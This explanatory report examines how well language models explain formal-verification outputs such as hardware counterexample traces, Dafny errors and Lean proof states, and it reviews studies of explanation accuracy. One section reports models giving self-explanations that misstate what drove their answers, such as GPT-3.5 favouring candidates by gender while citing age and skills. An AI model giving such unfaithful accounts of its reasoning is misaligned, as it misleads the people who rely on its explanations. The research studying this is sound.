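# Can language models accurately explain verification failures and proof states?

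## What do verification tools report when a check fails?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a program or circuit meets a precise statement of what it should do. Unlike testing, which tries a sample of inputs, a completed verification covers every input. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others developed logics for reasoning about programs. Proofs still take a lot of expert labour, so the method is mostly used for components where a fault would be expensive, such as processors, operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Mathematicians use closely related tools to check their proofs.

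When a check fails, the verification tool produces a formal object, which may be a table of signal values, an error message with line numbers, a goal that still lacks a proof, or a path through source code. In this report, an "artifact" is such an object together with the code or statement it refers to. Many of the engineers and students who encounter artifacts cannot read them. Large language models ("models" for short), the programs behind chatbots, can explain an artifact in a few paragraphs of plain English. Judging these explanations requires some familiarity with the artifacts, which vary considerably.

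### A model checker's trace

A model checker takes a property and a description of a system that moves from state to state, and searches for a run that breaks the property. In hardware, each step is a clock cycle, and engineers write the properties as assertions. If the model checker finds such a run, it returns it as a counterexample. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterexample as a concrete execution with the value of each signal at each cycle. A counterexample laid out step by step is called a trace.

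Take a small unit that receives requests on a signal `req` and answers them on a signal `ack`. It must acknowledge every request within two cycles. In the assertion language that hardware engineers use, the rule is

`req |-> ##[1:2] ack`

meaning that whenever `req` is 1, `ack` must be 1 either one or two cycles later. A third signal, `busy`, is 1 while the unit is occupied. The circuit raises `ack` only in the cycle after one in which a request was waiting and `busy` was 0. After a reset the unit runs a start-up task during cycle 1, so `busy` should be 1 in that cycle and 0 from cycle 2 on. A fault in the code holds it at 1 for a cycle too long, and the model checker returns this trace:

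| Cycle | `req` | `busy` | `ack` | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | waiting |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | waiting |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails |

The request arrives at cycle 1, so `ack` must be 1 at cycle 2 or 3. It is 0 at cycle 2 because the start-up task was still running at cycle 1, as expected. It misses the deadline because it is still 0 at cycle 3, since `busy` was still 1 at cycle 2.

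The trace shows that the assertion fails on this run, but it does not mark the 1 under `busy` at cycle 2 as the error. That value is wrong only because the designer meant the start-up task to last one cycle, and the table does not include that intention. Someone who saw only the table could just as well conclude that a two-cycle deadline is too strict, or that nothing should send requests to the unit so soon after a reset.

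Engineers rarely get even this much on the screen. In YosysHQ's *Getting started*, a guide to the open-source hardware verifier SBY, the log of a failed check on a small queue shows a status of FAIL and the path of a file that holds the trace. The engineer opens that file in a viewer that plots each signal over time. The assertion normally fails in the last cycle of the trace, according to YosysHQ's *FAQs relating to SBY*. The cause is usually earlier, by one cycle in the queue example. In industrial designs, Bai and colleagues note, the chain of causes can span hundreds of cycles.

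### A failed obligation in a program verifier

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Amazon Web Services uses it for critical parts of its access-management, storage and cryptography software. A Dafny programmer gives each method a contract, with preconditions that callers must meet and postconditions that the method must meet. The verifier turns the code and its contract into logical formulas called verification conditions. If these formulas are true for all values, the code meets the contract. The verifier passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy constraints on data such as numbers and arrays.

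To prove a condition, the verifier asks the solver for the opposite: values that fit everything established about the program and yet make the condition false. If no such values exist, the condition holds. *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (2021) has a tiny instance. A variable *x* starts at 0, the program calls a procedure whose contract promises only a result greater than 2, and the programmer asserts that the result is 3. With *x′* for the value after the call, the query is

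*x* = 0 ∧ *x′* > 2 ∧ ¬(*x′* = 3)

and a solver would typically answer "sat" (satisfiable) and offer *x* = 0, *x′* = 4. The solver may also answer "unknown" or run out of time. In those cases it can still propose values, with no guarantee that they satisfy the query.

Dafny doesn't show users any of these values by default. A typical error, reproduced in *DafnyBench* (2024), a set of Dafny programs for testing models, is "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path", followed by the position of the postcondition. This message claims only that the proof failed. The same output also contains the message "index out of range", which looks like a statement of fact but also means only that Dafny found no proof that the index stays in range.

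Dafny also prints a counterexample on request. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) defines a counterexample as a pair ⟨σ, π⟩, where σ gives the values of the variables and π lists the executed program lines in order. Dafny gives one counterexample per failed condition unless the user looks for more, so the same condition may also fail along paths that the report omits. The report therefore doesn't support a claim that the condition fails only under particular circumstances.

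### A Lean proof state

Lean is a proof assistant: the user builds a proof with commands known as tactics, and Lean checks each step. What the user reads along the way is the proof state, which lists the hypotheses available and the goals still open. Suppose someone sets out to prove *n* + *k* = *k* + *n* for natural numbers by induction on *n* and deals only with the case of zero. Lean reports an unsolved goal:

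```
case succ
k : Nat
n✝ : Nat
a✝ : n✝ + k = k + n✝
⊢ n✝ + 1 + k = k + (n✝ + 1)
```

The lines above ⊢ are hypotheses. `k` and `n✝` are arbitrary natural numbers, and `a✝` is the induction hypothesis, which assumes the equation holds for `n✝`. The statement after ⊢ is what remains to be proved. The daggers mark names that the user cannot type, either because Lean generated them or because a later name hides them. Lean's reference manual describes other conventions that can confuse newcomers. Lean replaces proofs inside a formula, and very deeply nested formulas, with a placeholder, so the printed goal may omit part of the real one. A name that begins with a question mark stands for a value that has not been chosen yet.

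A proof state contains no counterexample, and an unsolved goal may be true or false. The goal above is true and needs a few more steps. Suppose instead that the hypotheses are *i* < *j* and *j* < *k*, and the goal is *i* < *k*. The transitivity rule replaces the goal with two new ones, *i* < ?*m* and ?*m* < *k*. If the user picks *j* for ?*m*, both goals match hypotheses and the proof is done. If the user picks *k*, the second goal becomes *k* < *k*, which is false even though the theorem is still true. The printed state does not show that the user's choice caused this.

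Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every finished proof but not the error messages. According to Lean's manual, a faulty tactic can therefore mislead the user with a confusing message but cannot get a wrong proof accepted.

### A static-analysis alert

Static analysers look for likely faults in source code without running it, and they need no specification from the programmer. Many of them follow data. An analyser for web applications might mark every value that arrives from outside as untrusted, track it through assignments and calls, and raise an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation. The alert then consists of a rule name and a path:

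```
12   id = request.args["id"]
18   query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + id
23   db.execute(query)
```

Text from a visitor enters at line 12, becomes part of a database command at line 18 and runs at line 23. An attacker could write a command of their own into `id`, a fault that goes by the name of SQL injection. The path resembles a trace, but it lists places and no values, and the analyser has not shown that one run of the program can visit all three with a harmful value in hand. If line 15 turns away every `id` that contains anything other than digits, and the analyser does not recognise that check as a safeguard, the alert is a false alarm. (An analyser can also pass over a real fault in silence.)

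### What a failure can mean

When a check fails, the tool may have found a real violation, meaning that some execution breaks the property. It may instead have reported a spurious counterexample, with values that no execution produces, or found neither a violation nor a proof.

A short method, adapted from Dafny's introductory guide, shows how a true statement fails:

```
method CountTo(n: nat)
{
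  var i := 0;           // start of the count
  while i < n
    invariant i >= 0    // the only fact stated about the loop
  {
    i := i + 1;         // one step per pass
  }
  assert i == n;
}
```

The loop counts from 0 to *n*. The assertion at the end is true for every natural number *n*, but Dafny still rejects it.

This happens because the verifier reasons about a loop from its invariant, a statement that holds when the loop begins and after each pass. It does not follow the passes one by one, because a loop may run any number of times. According to Dafny's documentation, the user always has to supply the invariant. Here the invariant is only 0 ≤ *i*. After the loop, the solver therefore has two facts about *i*, the invariant and *n* ≤ *i*, which holds because the loop has stopped. The values *n* = 3 and *i* = 7 satisfy both and contradict the assertion, but no run of the program reaches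 them. The sentence "*i* can exceed *n*" is thus false of the program, even though it is a fair account of the facts the solver had.

The fix is to strengthen the invariant to 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, which doesn't change what the program does. The new invariant holds at the start because *i* is 0 and *n* is not negative. Each pass preserves it because a pass begins only if *i* < *n*, and adding 1 then leaves *i* at most *n*. After the loop, the solver can derive *i* = *n* from *i* ≤ *n* and *n* ≤ *i*, so the proof succeeds.

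Before reaching this invariant, the guide tries 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. Dafny correctly rejects that one too, because in real executions the last iteration takes *i* from *n* − 1 to *n*, which violates the invariant. The same ten lines can therefore produce one error about a true statement and another about a false one, and the messages do little to distinguish them.

Sometimes a check fails because the solver is missing a fact of arithmetic. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou et al., 2025) describes a method that takes a non-negative price and a percentage between 0 and 100, and returns that percentage of the price. Dafny could not prove that the result is non-negative. The proof involves multiplying two unknowns, no algorithm can decide all problems of that kind, and the solver's heuristics did not cover this case. The error went away once the programmer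 stated that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Sequences and sets cause similar trouble. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) reports that users often have to prove seemingly trivial facts about them, since the solver works on low-level formulas that no longer contain the original concepts. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) shows two preconditions with the same meaning, one of which leads to verification errors.

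Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015), in *Your Proof Fails?*, brought the causes together in one C program. It works on arrays that start with 0 and in which each element exceeds the one before it by at most 1, and it computes the next such array in a series. The whole program verifies. They then considered four slips, each of which makes the proof fail:

| Slip | What is actually wrong |
|---|---|
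| Omitting a precondition on the input array | Code and specification disagree |
| Adding 2 to an element where the algorithm adds 1 | Code and specification disagree |
| Declaring that a loop may change the array, which it never does | The loop's contract is too weak |
| Omitting a lemma about the size of the elements | The prover cannot finish unaided |

Only the first two slips make the code and its specification disagree, and only the second is an error in the code. Petiot and colleagues knew of no technique at the time that could tell these causes apart automatically. Their remedy was to generate tests. If running the program on a test input violates an annotation, that confirms a real disagreement, which a solver's values alone cannot do.

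Failures reported by hardware tools can be ambiguous in the same way. One common proof method has a base case, which checks that the assertion holds for the first few cycles after a reset, and an induction step, which checks that if the assertion has held for several cycles in a row, it holds in the next. A base-case failure is a legitimate failure of the assertion, as YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* explain, whereas an induction failure means only that the tool could not complete the proof. Both failures come with a trace, but the induction trace starts from an arbitrary state, which the circuit may never enter. After repairing `busy` in the example above, an engineer could still get a trace with the same four rows from the induction step, but cycle 0 would no longer be a reset.

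### Why the reports are hard to read

According to figures that Bai and colleagues cite, debugging takes up nearly half of verification engineers' time, and a single counterexample can delay a design for hours or days. The engineer works backwards from the failure, finding which earlier values caused each value and checking the code and specification along the way. Commercial tools display waveforms well and can identify the immediate causes of a single value on request. For the trace above, such a query would link `ack` = 0 at cycle 3 to `busy` = 1 at cycle 2. The engineer still has to combine these links into an explanation and decide where it should start.

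Counterexamples from program verifiers are also hard to read because they describe the solver's formulas, which use internal names for memory and types. Even for a short method, a counterexample can exceed a thousand lines, and its integers tend to mean nothing to the programmer. An open-source tool released in 2022 rewrites these counterexamples in Dafny's own syntax, so a user debugging the counting loop might see *n* = 3 and *i* = 7 instead of pages of solver output. Fedchin, Dean and colleagues later reused the tool's extraction step to generate tests in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*.

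A counterexample can be spurious even when it is printed in the program's own syntax. Dafny now prints a counterexample as assumptions that the user can paste into the program, but its reference manual warns that the values may not actually violate the assertion and "should be inspected manually and treated as a hint". *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) reports that "there is still much to be desired" after several person-years of work on counterexamples in SPARK, a verifier for the language Ada. SPARK now shows counterexamples by default only at higher levels of proof effort, because spurious ones confused people.

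The most detailed account of users' experience comes from interviews by Mugnier and colleagues. Between September 2024 and March 2025, they interviewed 14 people for about an hour each. All had worked on Dafny projects of more than 500 lines, and most had years of practice. The error messages gave the location of a failure but not the reason, and participants called the verifier a "black box thing" that "spits out a no". One participant summed up the difficulty by asking, "Who's wrong, you or Dafny?" Another participant asked how to tell which of the thousand things involved in an assertion was causing the problem.

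Their usual method is to add assertions to the code, much as other programmers add breakpoints, and see which ones Dafny accepts. This works but is slow, and one professor recalled a proof that had needed 50 assertions at some intermediate point. It also requires a decent guess about what is missing. In the price example, an inexperienced user had added an assertion about the division, but the gap was in the multiplication. Both professors in the group envied proof assistants such as Lean, which display the available facts at every step, because Dafny users have to keep track of those facts themselves.

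These recollections come from people recruited largely through Dafny's maintainers and personal contacts, none of them complete beginners. They show where experienced users get stuck but not how often, and novices presumably fare worse. A study with engineers at Bosch examined the same difficulty in industry. Dafny participants with a background in formal methods often wanted to know the root cause of a failed proof, while those from ordinary software engineering tended to prefer a suggested fix that let them move on.

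### Where models now supply explanations

Hardware debugging is one area where researchers have used models this way. FVDebug, which Bai and colleagues built at Nvidia, first turns a trace into a graph whose nodes are events such as "`busy` is 1 at cycle 2" and whose arrows run from cause to effect. A model then gives arguments for and against treating each event as suspicious, assembles competing explanations of the failure and writes a report with proposed code changes. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) uses a model to explain briefly which signal was responsible, what type of failure occurred and why the assertion fired. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, had models explain problems that appear when engineers simulate a circuit or translate its code into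 hardware. Start-ups also advertise such products, but Bai and colleagues found few technical details about them.

For programs and proofs, the reader of the explanation is often another run of a model. Tan describes systems that feed messages from Lean or Dafny back to a model, which revises its proof and tries again. *ExVerus* (2026), which repairs proofs in Verus, a verifier for Rust, also has the model interpret the counterexample. The model is told that the values may be spurious and asked to reason about whether the program can reach them. If it can, the invariant is false and needs to be weakened or removed. If it cannot, the invariant is true but too weak. A model that confuses the two cases will make the wrong repair. On the counting loop, a correct reading would attribute *n* = 3, *i* = 7 to an invariant that is too weak, and would identify the failed invariant 0 ≤ *i* < *n* as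 false.

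## When is an explanation of a tool's report faithful?

Someone who calls an explanation accurate may mean that it matches the artifact, matches the reasoning that led the model to write it, names the root cause (the fault in the code, specification or proof that produced the failure), sounds right, or helps. An explanation can have any one of these five properties and lack another, and the request-and-acknowledge trace has an example of each. In that trace, the acknowledgement misses its deadline at cycle 3 because `busy` is still 1 at cycle 2, and the root cause is a start-up task that runs one cycle too long.

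| Property | What it requires | A case where it holds and another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the artifact | The explanation says only what the artifact supports and omits nothing essential | "The request at cycle 1 had until cycle 3 for its acknowledgement. `busy` was still 1 at cycle 2, so none came and the assertion failed at cycle 3." All of this is right, but it does not name the root cause. |
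| Faithful to the model's reasoning | The explanation gives the considerations that actually led the model to its answer | A model blames the clock because the engineer's note mentioned clock trouble, and it says so. Nothing in the trace supports the diagnosis. |
| Correct about the root cause | The explanation names the fault that produced the failure | "The start-up task runs too long, as `busy` = 1 at cycle 3 shows." The diagnosis is right, but `busy` is 0 at cycle 3. |
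| Plausible | The explanation convinces its reader | "A clock fault delayed the acknowledgement" convinces an engineer who has had clock trouble before. It is false. |
| Useful | The explanation helps the reader find or fix the fault | "A clock fault is holding `busy` high" sends the engineer to the code that clears `busy`, where the real error is. |

How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. People who ask a model to explain a trace often cannot read it themselves, so their approval is weak evidence that the explanation matches the trace.

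Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". They are referring to explanations of the model's reasoning, but the point applies at least as well to explanations of the artifact. The engineer who finds the real error while looking for a clock fault is lucky, and another might spend the day checking the clock. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness either. An explanation with a sentence for every signal value over 300 cycles would be faithful to the trace but no easier to read.

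### Soundness and completeness

Faithfulness to the artifact has two parts, since the explanation should add nothing and leave out nothing essential. Each part gives a ratio:

soundness = claims that the artifact supports ÷ all claims in the explanation

completeness = essential facts that the explanation states ÷ all essential facts in the artifact

Take this explanation of the trace:

> The request at cycle 1 is never acknowledged because busy stays high; the assertion fails at cycle 2 owing to a clock fault.

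It makes five claims.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A request arrives at cycle 1 | Yes | `req` is 1 at cycle 1 |
| The request never gets an acknowledgement | No | The trace ends at cycle 3 |
| `busy` staying high held the acknowledgement back | Yes | The circuit raises `ack` only after a cycle in which `busy` is 0 |
| The assertion fails at cycle 2 | No | It fails at cycle 3 |
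| A clock fault is responsible | No | Nothing in the trace or the code points to one |

The artifact supports two of the five claims, so soundness is 2/5, or 0.4. For completeness, suppose there are four essential facts: a request arrived at cycle 1, its acknowledgement was due by cycle 3, `busy` was still 1 at cycle 2 and blocked it, and the assertion failed at cycle 3. The explanation includes the request's arrival and the effect of `busy`, so completeness is 2/4, or 0.5.

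Both figures depend on how the grader counts. If a grader splits the claim about `busy` into "`busy` is 1 at cycles 1 and 2" and "this held the acknowledgement back", soundness is 3/6. If a grader adds "`ack` is 0 at cycles 2 and 3" to the essential facts, completeness is 3/5, because "never acknowledged" implies that fact. Scores are comparable only if the graders split claims the same way and agree on the list of facts beforehand. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* instead uses four yes-or-no criteria (right cycle, right signal, right mechanism, no unsupported claims) and counts an explanation as faithful only if it meets all four.

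It makes sense to accept an explanation only if its soundness is 1. If the explanation above also correctly gave the values of five more cells in the table, its soundness would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, but it would still direct the engineer to the wrong cycle and to a working clock. A reader who needs the explanation usually can't tell which claims are false, so each false claim puts the true ones in doubt. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly argue that in high-stakes uses, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation.

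Completeness, however, depends on the reader, because different readers need different facts. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, a 2009 paper by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues on IBM's hardware model checker, describes an engineer who writes the specification and leaves repairs to the circuit's designer. This engineer first wants to know at which cycle the assertion failed and which of its conditions was violated. Only the signals in the assertion matter for that, so an explanation for this reader can omit `busy`. The designer needs to know about `busy` more than anything else, and a student may first need to know what the assertion means.

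Some facts are essential for every reader, though. If a solver returns *n* = 3 and *i* = 7 for the counting loop, the explanation needs to say that the program may be unable to reach those values. Without that warning, it would leave the reader with a false belief about the program, even if every sentence about the solver's values were true.

### Why "never" goes too far

The trace stops at cycle 3, and an acknowledgement could still come at cycle 4. It probably would, since `busy` is back to 0 at cycle 3 and the request is still waiting.

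Beer and colleagues define a statement as true of a finite trace if it holds however the trace continues, false if it fails however the trace continues, and unknown otherwise. "The request gets an acknowledgement within two cycles" is false once cycle 3 is over, because nothing that happens later can undo a missed deadline. "The request never gets an acknowledgement" is unknown at that point, because it would be true if `ack` stayed at 0 for good and false if `ack` rose at cycle 4.

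The tool's report supports the wording "not acknowledged within two cycles". An engineer who reads "never" instead may look for a lost request or a hung unit, when the actual problem is a one-cycle delay.

Some traces do support the claim that something "never" happens, but only in the run they show. When a property requires something to happen eventually, without a deadline, a model checker refutes it with a trace that ends in a loop. In one example from Beer and colleagues, the rule is that whenever one process becomes active, a second must become active later. Cycle 11 of the trace is identical to cycle 9, so the system can repeat the same steps forever without the second process becoming active.

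### What "because" adds

A reader can check that `busy` is 1 at cycle 2 by looking at one cell of the table. But saying that the acknowledgement didn't come in time because `busy` was 1 implies that it would have come in time if `busy` had been 0. The trace records only what happened, so to check this the reader also needs the circuit's code, or some other way to work out what the circuit would have done.

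*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a natural explanation is wrong. A bot handles proposed changes to a program. Once a change is under review, the bot merges it at the next step and outputs "hold", whatever else happens. In one case, the tests fail, nobody approves the change, and the bot outputs "hold". It would be wrong to say that the bot did so because the tests failed, since the output would have been the same if they had passed.

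They used such systems to measure how well models handle each kind of claim. The models received a system's complete rules and a trace. In one task the models worked out each step of a run, and in the other they named the inputs necessary for a given output. The instructions stated the counterfactual test to apply. DeepSeek R1 got 96% of steps right when following the rules forward, but only 32% when naming necessary inputs, measured on steps where at least one input was necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% and 33%.

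Most of the errors came from naming inputs that weren't necessary. Haiku 4.5 and the DeepSeek models that answered without extended reasoning named about 94% of the necessary inputs, but only about 48% of the inputs they named were necessary. Newer models may score higher, but a model that can follow a trace well can still be poor at saying what caused the result.

### Counterfactual causes of a counterexample

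Verification researchers had to define "cause" long before language models wrote explanations, because they wanted tools to compute causes. *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2004) adapts the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which an effect depends on a cause if, in the possible worlds most like ours but without the cause, the effect is absent too. The paper replaces possible worlds with runs of a program, and measures the distance between two runs by the number of variables whose values differ. An error *e* then depends on a condition *c* in a run *a* if both hold in *a*, and some run with neither *c* nor *e* is closer to *a* than any run that has *e* without *c*.

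Groce's tool takes a failing run of a C program, finds the closest run that passes, and displays the differences. In one example, the program finds the smallest and largest of three numbers. Line 11 should store the second number as the smallest, but stores it as the largest. The closest passing run changes the third input from 2,147,483,615 to 0. The program then passes by accident, because the second number is no longer the smallest. So "The assertion fails because the third input is so large" is a correct counterfactual claim about this run, but it draws the reader's attention away from the bug on line 11.

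A different problem arises when a failure has more causes than it needs. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw does not count as a cause under the simple test. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by allowing a contingency, a change to other facts that leaves the effect in place. If Billy does not throw, the bottle still breaks, but only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. They also require that no smaller part of the cause would be enough, which keeps out irrelevant facts.

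Beer and colleagues adapted this definition to traces, treating a trace as a grid with one cell for each signal at each cycle. A cell is a cause of the first failure if flipping its value stops the assertion from failing, either alone or after changes to other cells that do not stop the failure by themselves. IBM's tool marks these cells with red dots. On the request trace, it would mark `req` at cycle 1 and `ack` at cycles 2 and 3, because flipping any one of these values removes the failure.

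If a rule requires signals *a*, *b* and *c* all to be 1, and all three are 0 in the trace, there are also three red dots, but all three values have to change to satisfy the rule. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) criticises marked traces because the marks do not show whether events cause a failure separately or only together. Chockler describes a number that distinguishes the two cases, called the degree of responsibility. For each cause it is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would remove the failure. It is 1 for each dot in the request trace and 1/3 for each of *a*, *b* and *c*. An explanation in English can express the distinction with "any one of these" or "all three together", but a model can choose the wrong phrase.

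None of the three dots on the request trace is on `busy`, because the assertion doesn't mention that signal. Testing the explanation "because `busy` stays high" therefore requires going back to the circuit. If `busy` had been 0 at cycle 2, the circuit would have raised `ack` at cycle 3, in time for the deadline, so the explanation passes. The value of `busy` at cycle 1 passes the same test, because a 0 there would have produced an acknowledgement at cycle 2, but the designer intended that value. Bai and colleagues observed that earlier debugging methods often flagged harmless behaviour as suspicious, or missed the root cause because they did not trace causes across several cycles.

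Counterfactual tests can thus show that something contributed to a failure, but they do not identify which contributor is the root cause. The clock claim can't be tested this way, because neither the trace nor the code contains anything about the clock to change.

Whether a causal claim is correct can also depend on the definition of a cause. According to Chockler, Billy's throw also counts as a cause if the description of the bottle story leaves out which rock arrived first. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that Halpern and Pearl's central condition has several versions. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) defines causes relative to a chosen measure of similarity between traces, so a different measure can give different causes.

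The definitions of cause overlap. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) proves that a test based on the closest runs can recover the simple causes without which the effect would not have happened, in systems of yes-or-no variables. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the Halpern–Pearl definition to any setting in which counterfactual statements have a meaning. A grader still needs to choose one definition before marking a "because" as right or wrong, though not before marking a descriptive claim.

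### Faithfulness to the model's own reasoning

In most research on language models, "faithful" has a different meaning. A model's explanation of its answer is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

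Matton and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score. They change one concept in the question at a time and measure how much the model's answers shift, then record how often the explanations present that concept as a reason. The score is the correlation between these two measurements, so it is high when explanations cite the concepts that influence the answers.

The rival definition comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. On their account, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient and not for another who differs only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer would have mentioned age, and so would have helped an observer foresee the second. They compare the accuracy of such predictions with and without the explanation:

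normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts a model's behaviour 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The observers were also language models. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did help observers predict the models' behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve in a traffic dilemma, citing a "principle of not taking active measures", but swerved when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

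Researchers disagree about whether models have any special insight into their own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to that process. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour slightly better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and appeared in all five model families, which suggests that models have a little self-knowledge.

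Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that this kind of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe the true reasons for a model's output. They tested whether models behave consistently with their explanations, and the results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the faithfulness measures themselves. They altered the facts a model relied on so that they knew the reason for its answer. One version treated the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another as a lawyer. Both versions would answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one version is unfaithful to the other. A good measure should score the matching explanation higher. None of the seven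 measures beat chance on every task with both of the small models tested, and the best beat chance in five of eight comparisons. A simple measure based on prediction did very badly, partly because it often gave both explanations the same score, which counted as a failure. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the averaged gain that Mayne and colleagues use.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would not show whether an explanation of a trace is correct. Suppose a model attributes every missed deadline to the clock and gives that rule as its explanation. An observer who reads the explanation can predict the model's next diagnosis perfectly, so the explanation is faithful on the predictive definition, but the diagnosis is wrong for the request trace. An explanation can also be faithful to the trace but misdescribe how the model reached it. For example, a model may correctly attribute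 a delay to `busy` only because signals with that name often cause delays, while its explanation describes working through the circuit's logic.

The predictive measure that Mayne and colleagues propose concerns the model, and so far it applies to questions with a fixed choice of answers. Explanations of traces are usually free text, and extending the measure to free text is an open problem. One could apply the same idea to the artifact instead, for example by testing whether someone can reconstruct the trace from the explanation alone. An engineer who has the trace and the code can check an explanation without knowing how the model produced it. The model's reasoning matters more when the engineer is deciding whether to rely on the same model for the next trace without checking.

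## How accurately do language models explain counterexamples?

The most direct evidence comes from *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, in which three researchers at the University of Edinburgh had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight hardware counterexample traces. They marked the explanations against answers written before they ran the model. The paper is mainly about the quality of assertions that models write, some of which pass for trivial reasons, and the explanations are the last stage of a longer pipeline.

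The failures came from four circuits: a Fourier-transform unit, a display controller, a serial receiver and a unit that computes SHA-3 hashes. Software picked out the failed assertion, a short slice of the trace and the most relevant signal changes. The model then used these to write a short account of what had triggered the failure and which expectation it broke. The researchers had identified the failing cycle, the key signals and the mechanism by hand, and checked these answers in a second, blind pass.

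| Test | Original prompt | Refined prompt | Refined prompt, with hints for two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cycle | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right signal | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right mechanism | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| No unsupported signal claims | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Faithful (all four) | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

With the original prompt, two explanations had the right mechanism but the wrong cycle, one had the right cycle but the wrong mechanism, and two got both wrong. The perfect score on signals is partly due to the software, which had already narrowed down the candidates. The test for unsupported claims covered only claims about signals, such as an invented signal name, so an explanation with a false cycle number could still pass.

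### Naming the first divergence

The typical error was giving the wrong cycle for the failure. In longer traces, the model sometimes named the cycle at which signals first went wrong instead of the cycle at which the assertion failed. In the request-and-acknowledge trace, signals first go wrong at cycle 2, where `busy` should have dropped to 0, but the assertion fails at cycle 3, so "The assertion fails at cycle 2" is an example of this error. A designer would also want to know about cycle 2, because it is closer to the fault. But an engineer who believes that the assertion failed there will conclude that the circuit had only one cycle to respond, and may start questioning a correct deadline.

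The model also used broad labels such as "timing error" where the trace supported more specific ones. The refined prompt addressed both problems by giving the model the failing step and describing each class of failure more clearly.

The model therefore no longer had to find the cycle, and its 6 of 6 on that test shows only that it can repeat a number from its prompt. This doesn't matter in practice, because the verification tool can supply the cycle in which the assertion failed. Software can also work out which values in the trace are responsible, as IBM's tool does with its red dots, so there is little reason to leave either question to a language model. Chockler notes that IBM's tool needs only the trace and the property, so it can work with any model checker. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) compute both the events that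 together guarantee the violation and the events that could be changed to remove it. In the request trace, the three values with red dots together guarantee the failure.

The improvement from 3 of 8 to 6 of 6 is hard to judge because the second score leaves out the two hardest cases, which needed hints written specially for them. On the remaining six, the original prompt got between one and three right. The researchers' conservative estimate for the refined prompt is at least 6 of 8, or 75%.

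Eight traces are very few. Even if they were a random sample of hardware failures, 3 of 8 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and 6 of 6 with any rate above 54%. They are not a random sample, because the researchers produced the failures by planting small faults in working circuits, a method called mutation. The fault is therefore always in the circuit, whereas in ordinary projects the assertion may be wrong, or the engineer may have forgotten to rule out an impossible input. The researchers leave failures from real projects to future work.

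A bigger problem is that the refined prompt corrects errors the model made on these same traces, and the study did not test it on new ones. The study shows that a person who knows the right answers can adjust a prompt until a handful of explanations are correct. The 3 of 8 result may be a better guide to how an untuned prompt would perform on a new trace.

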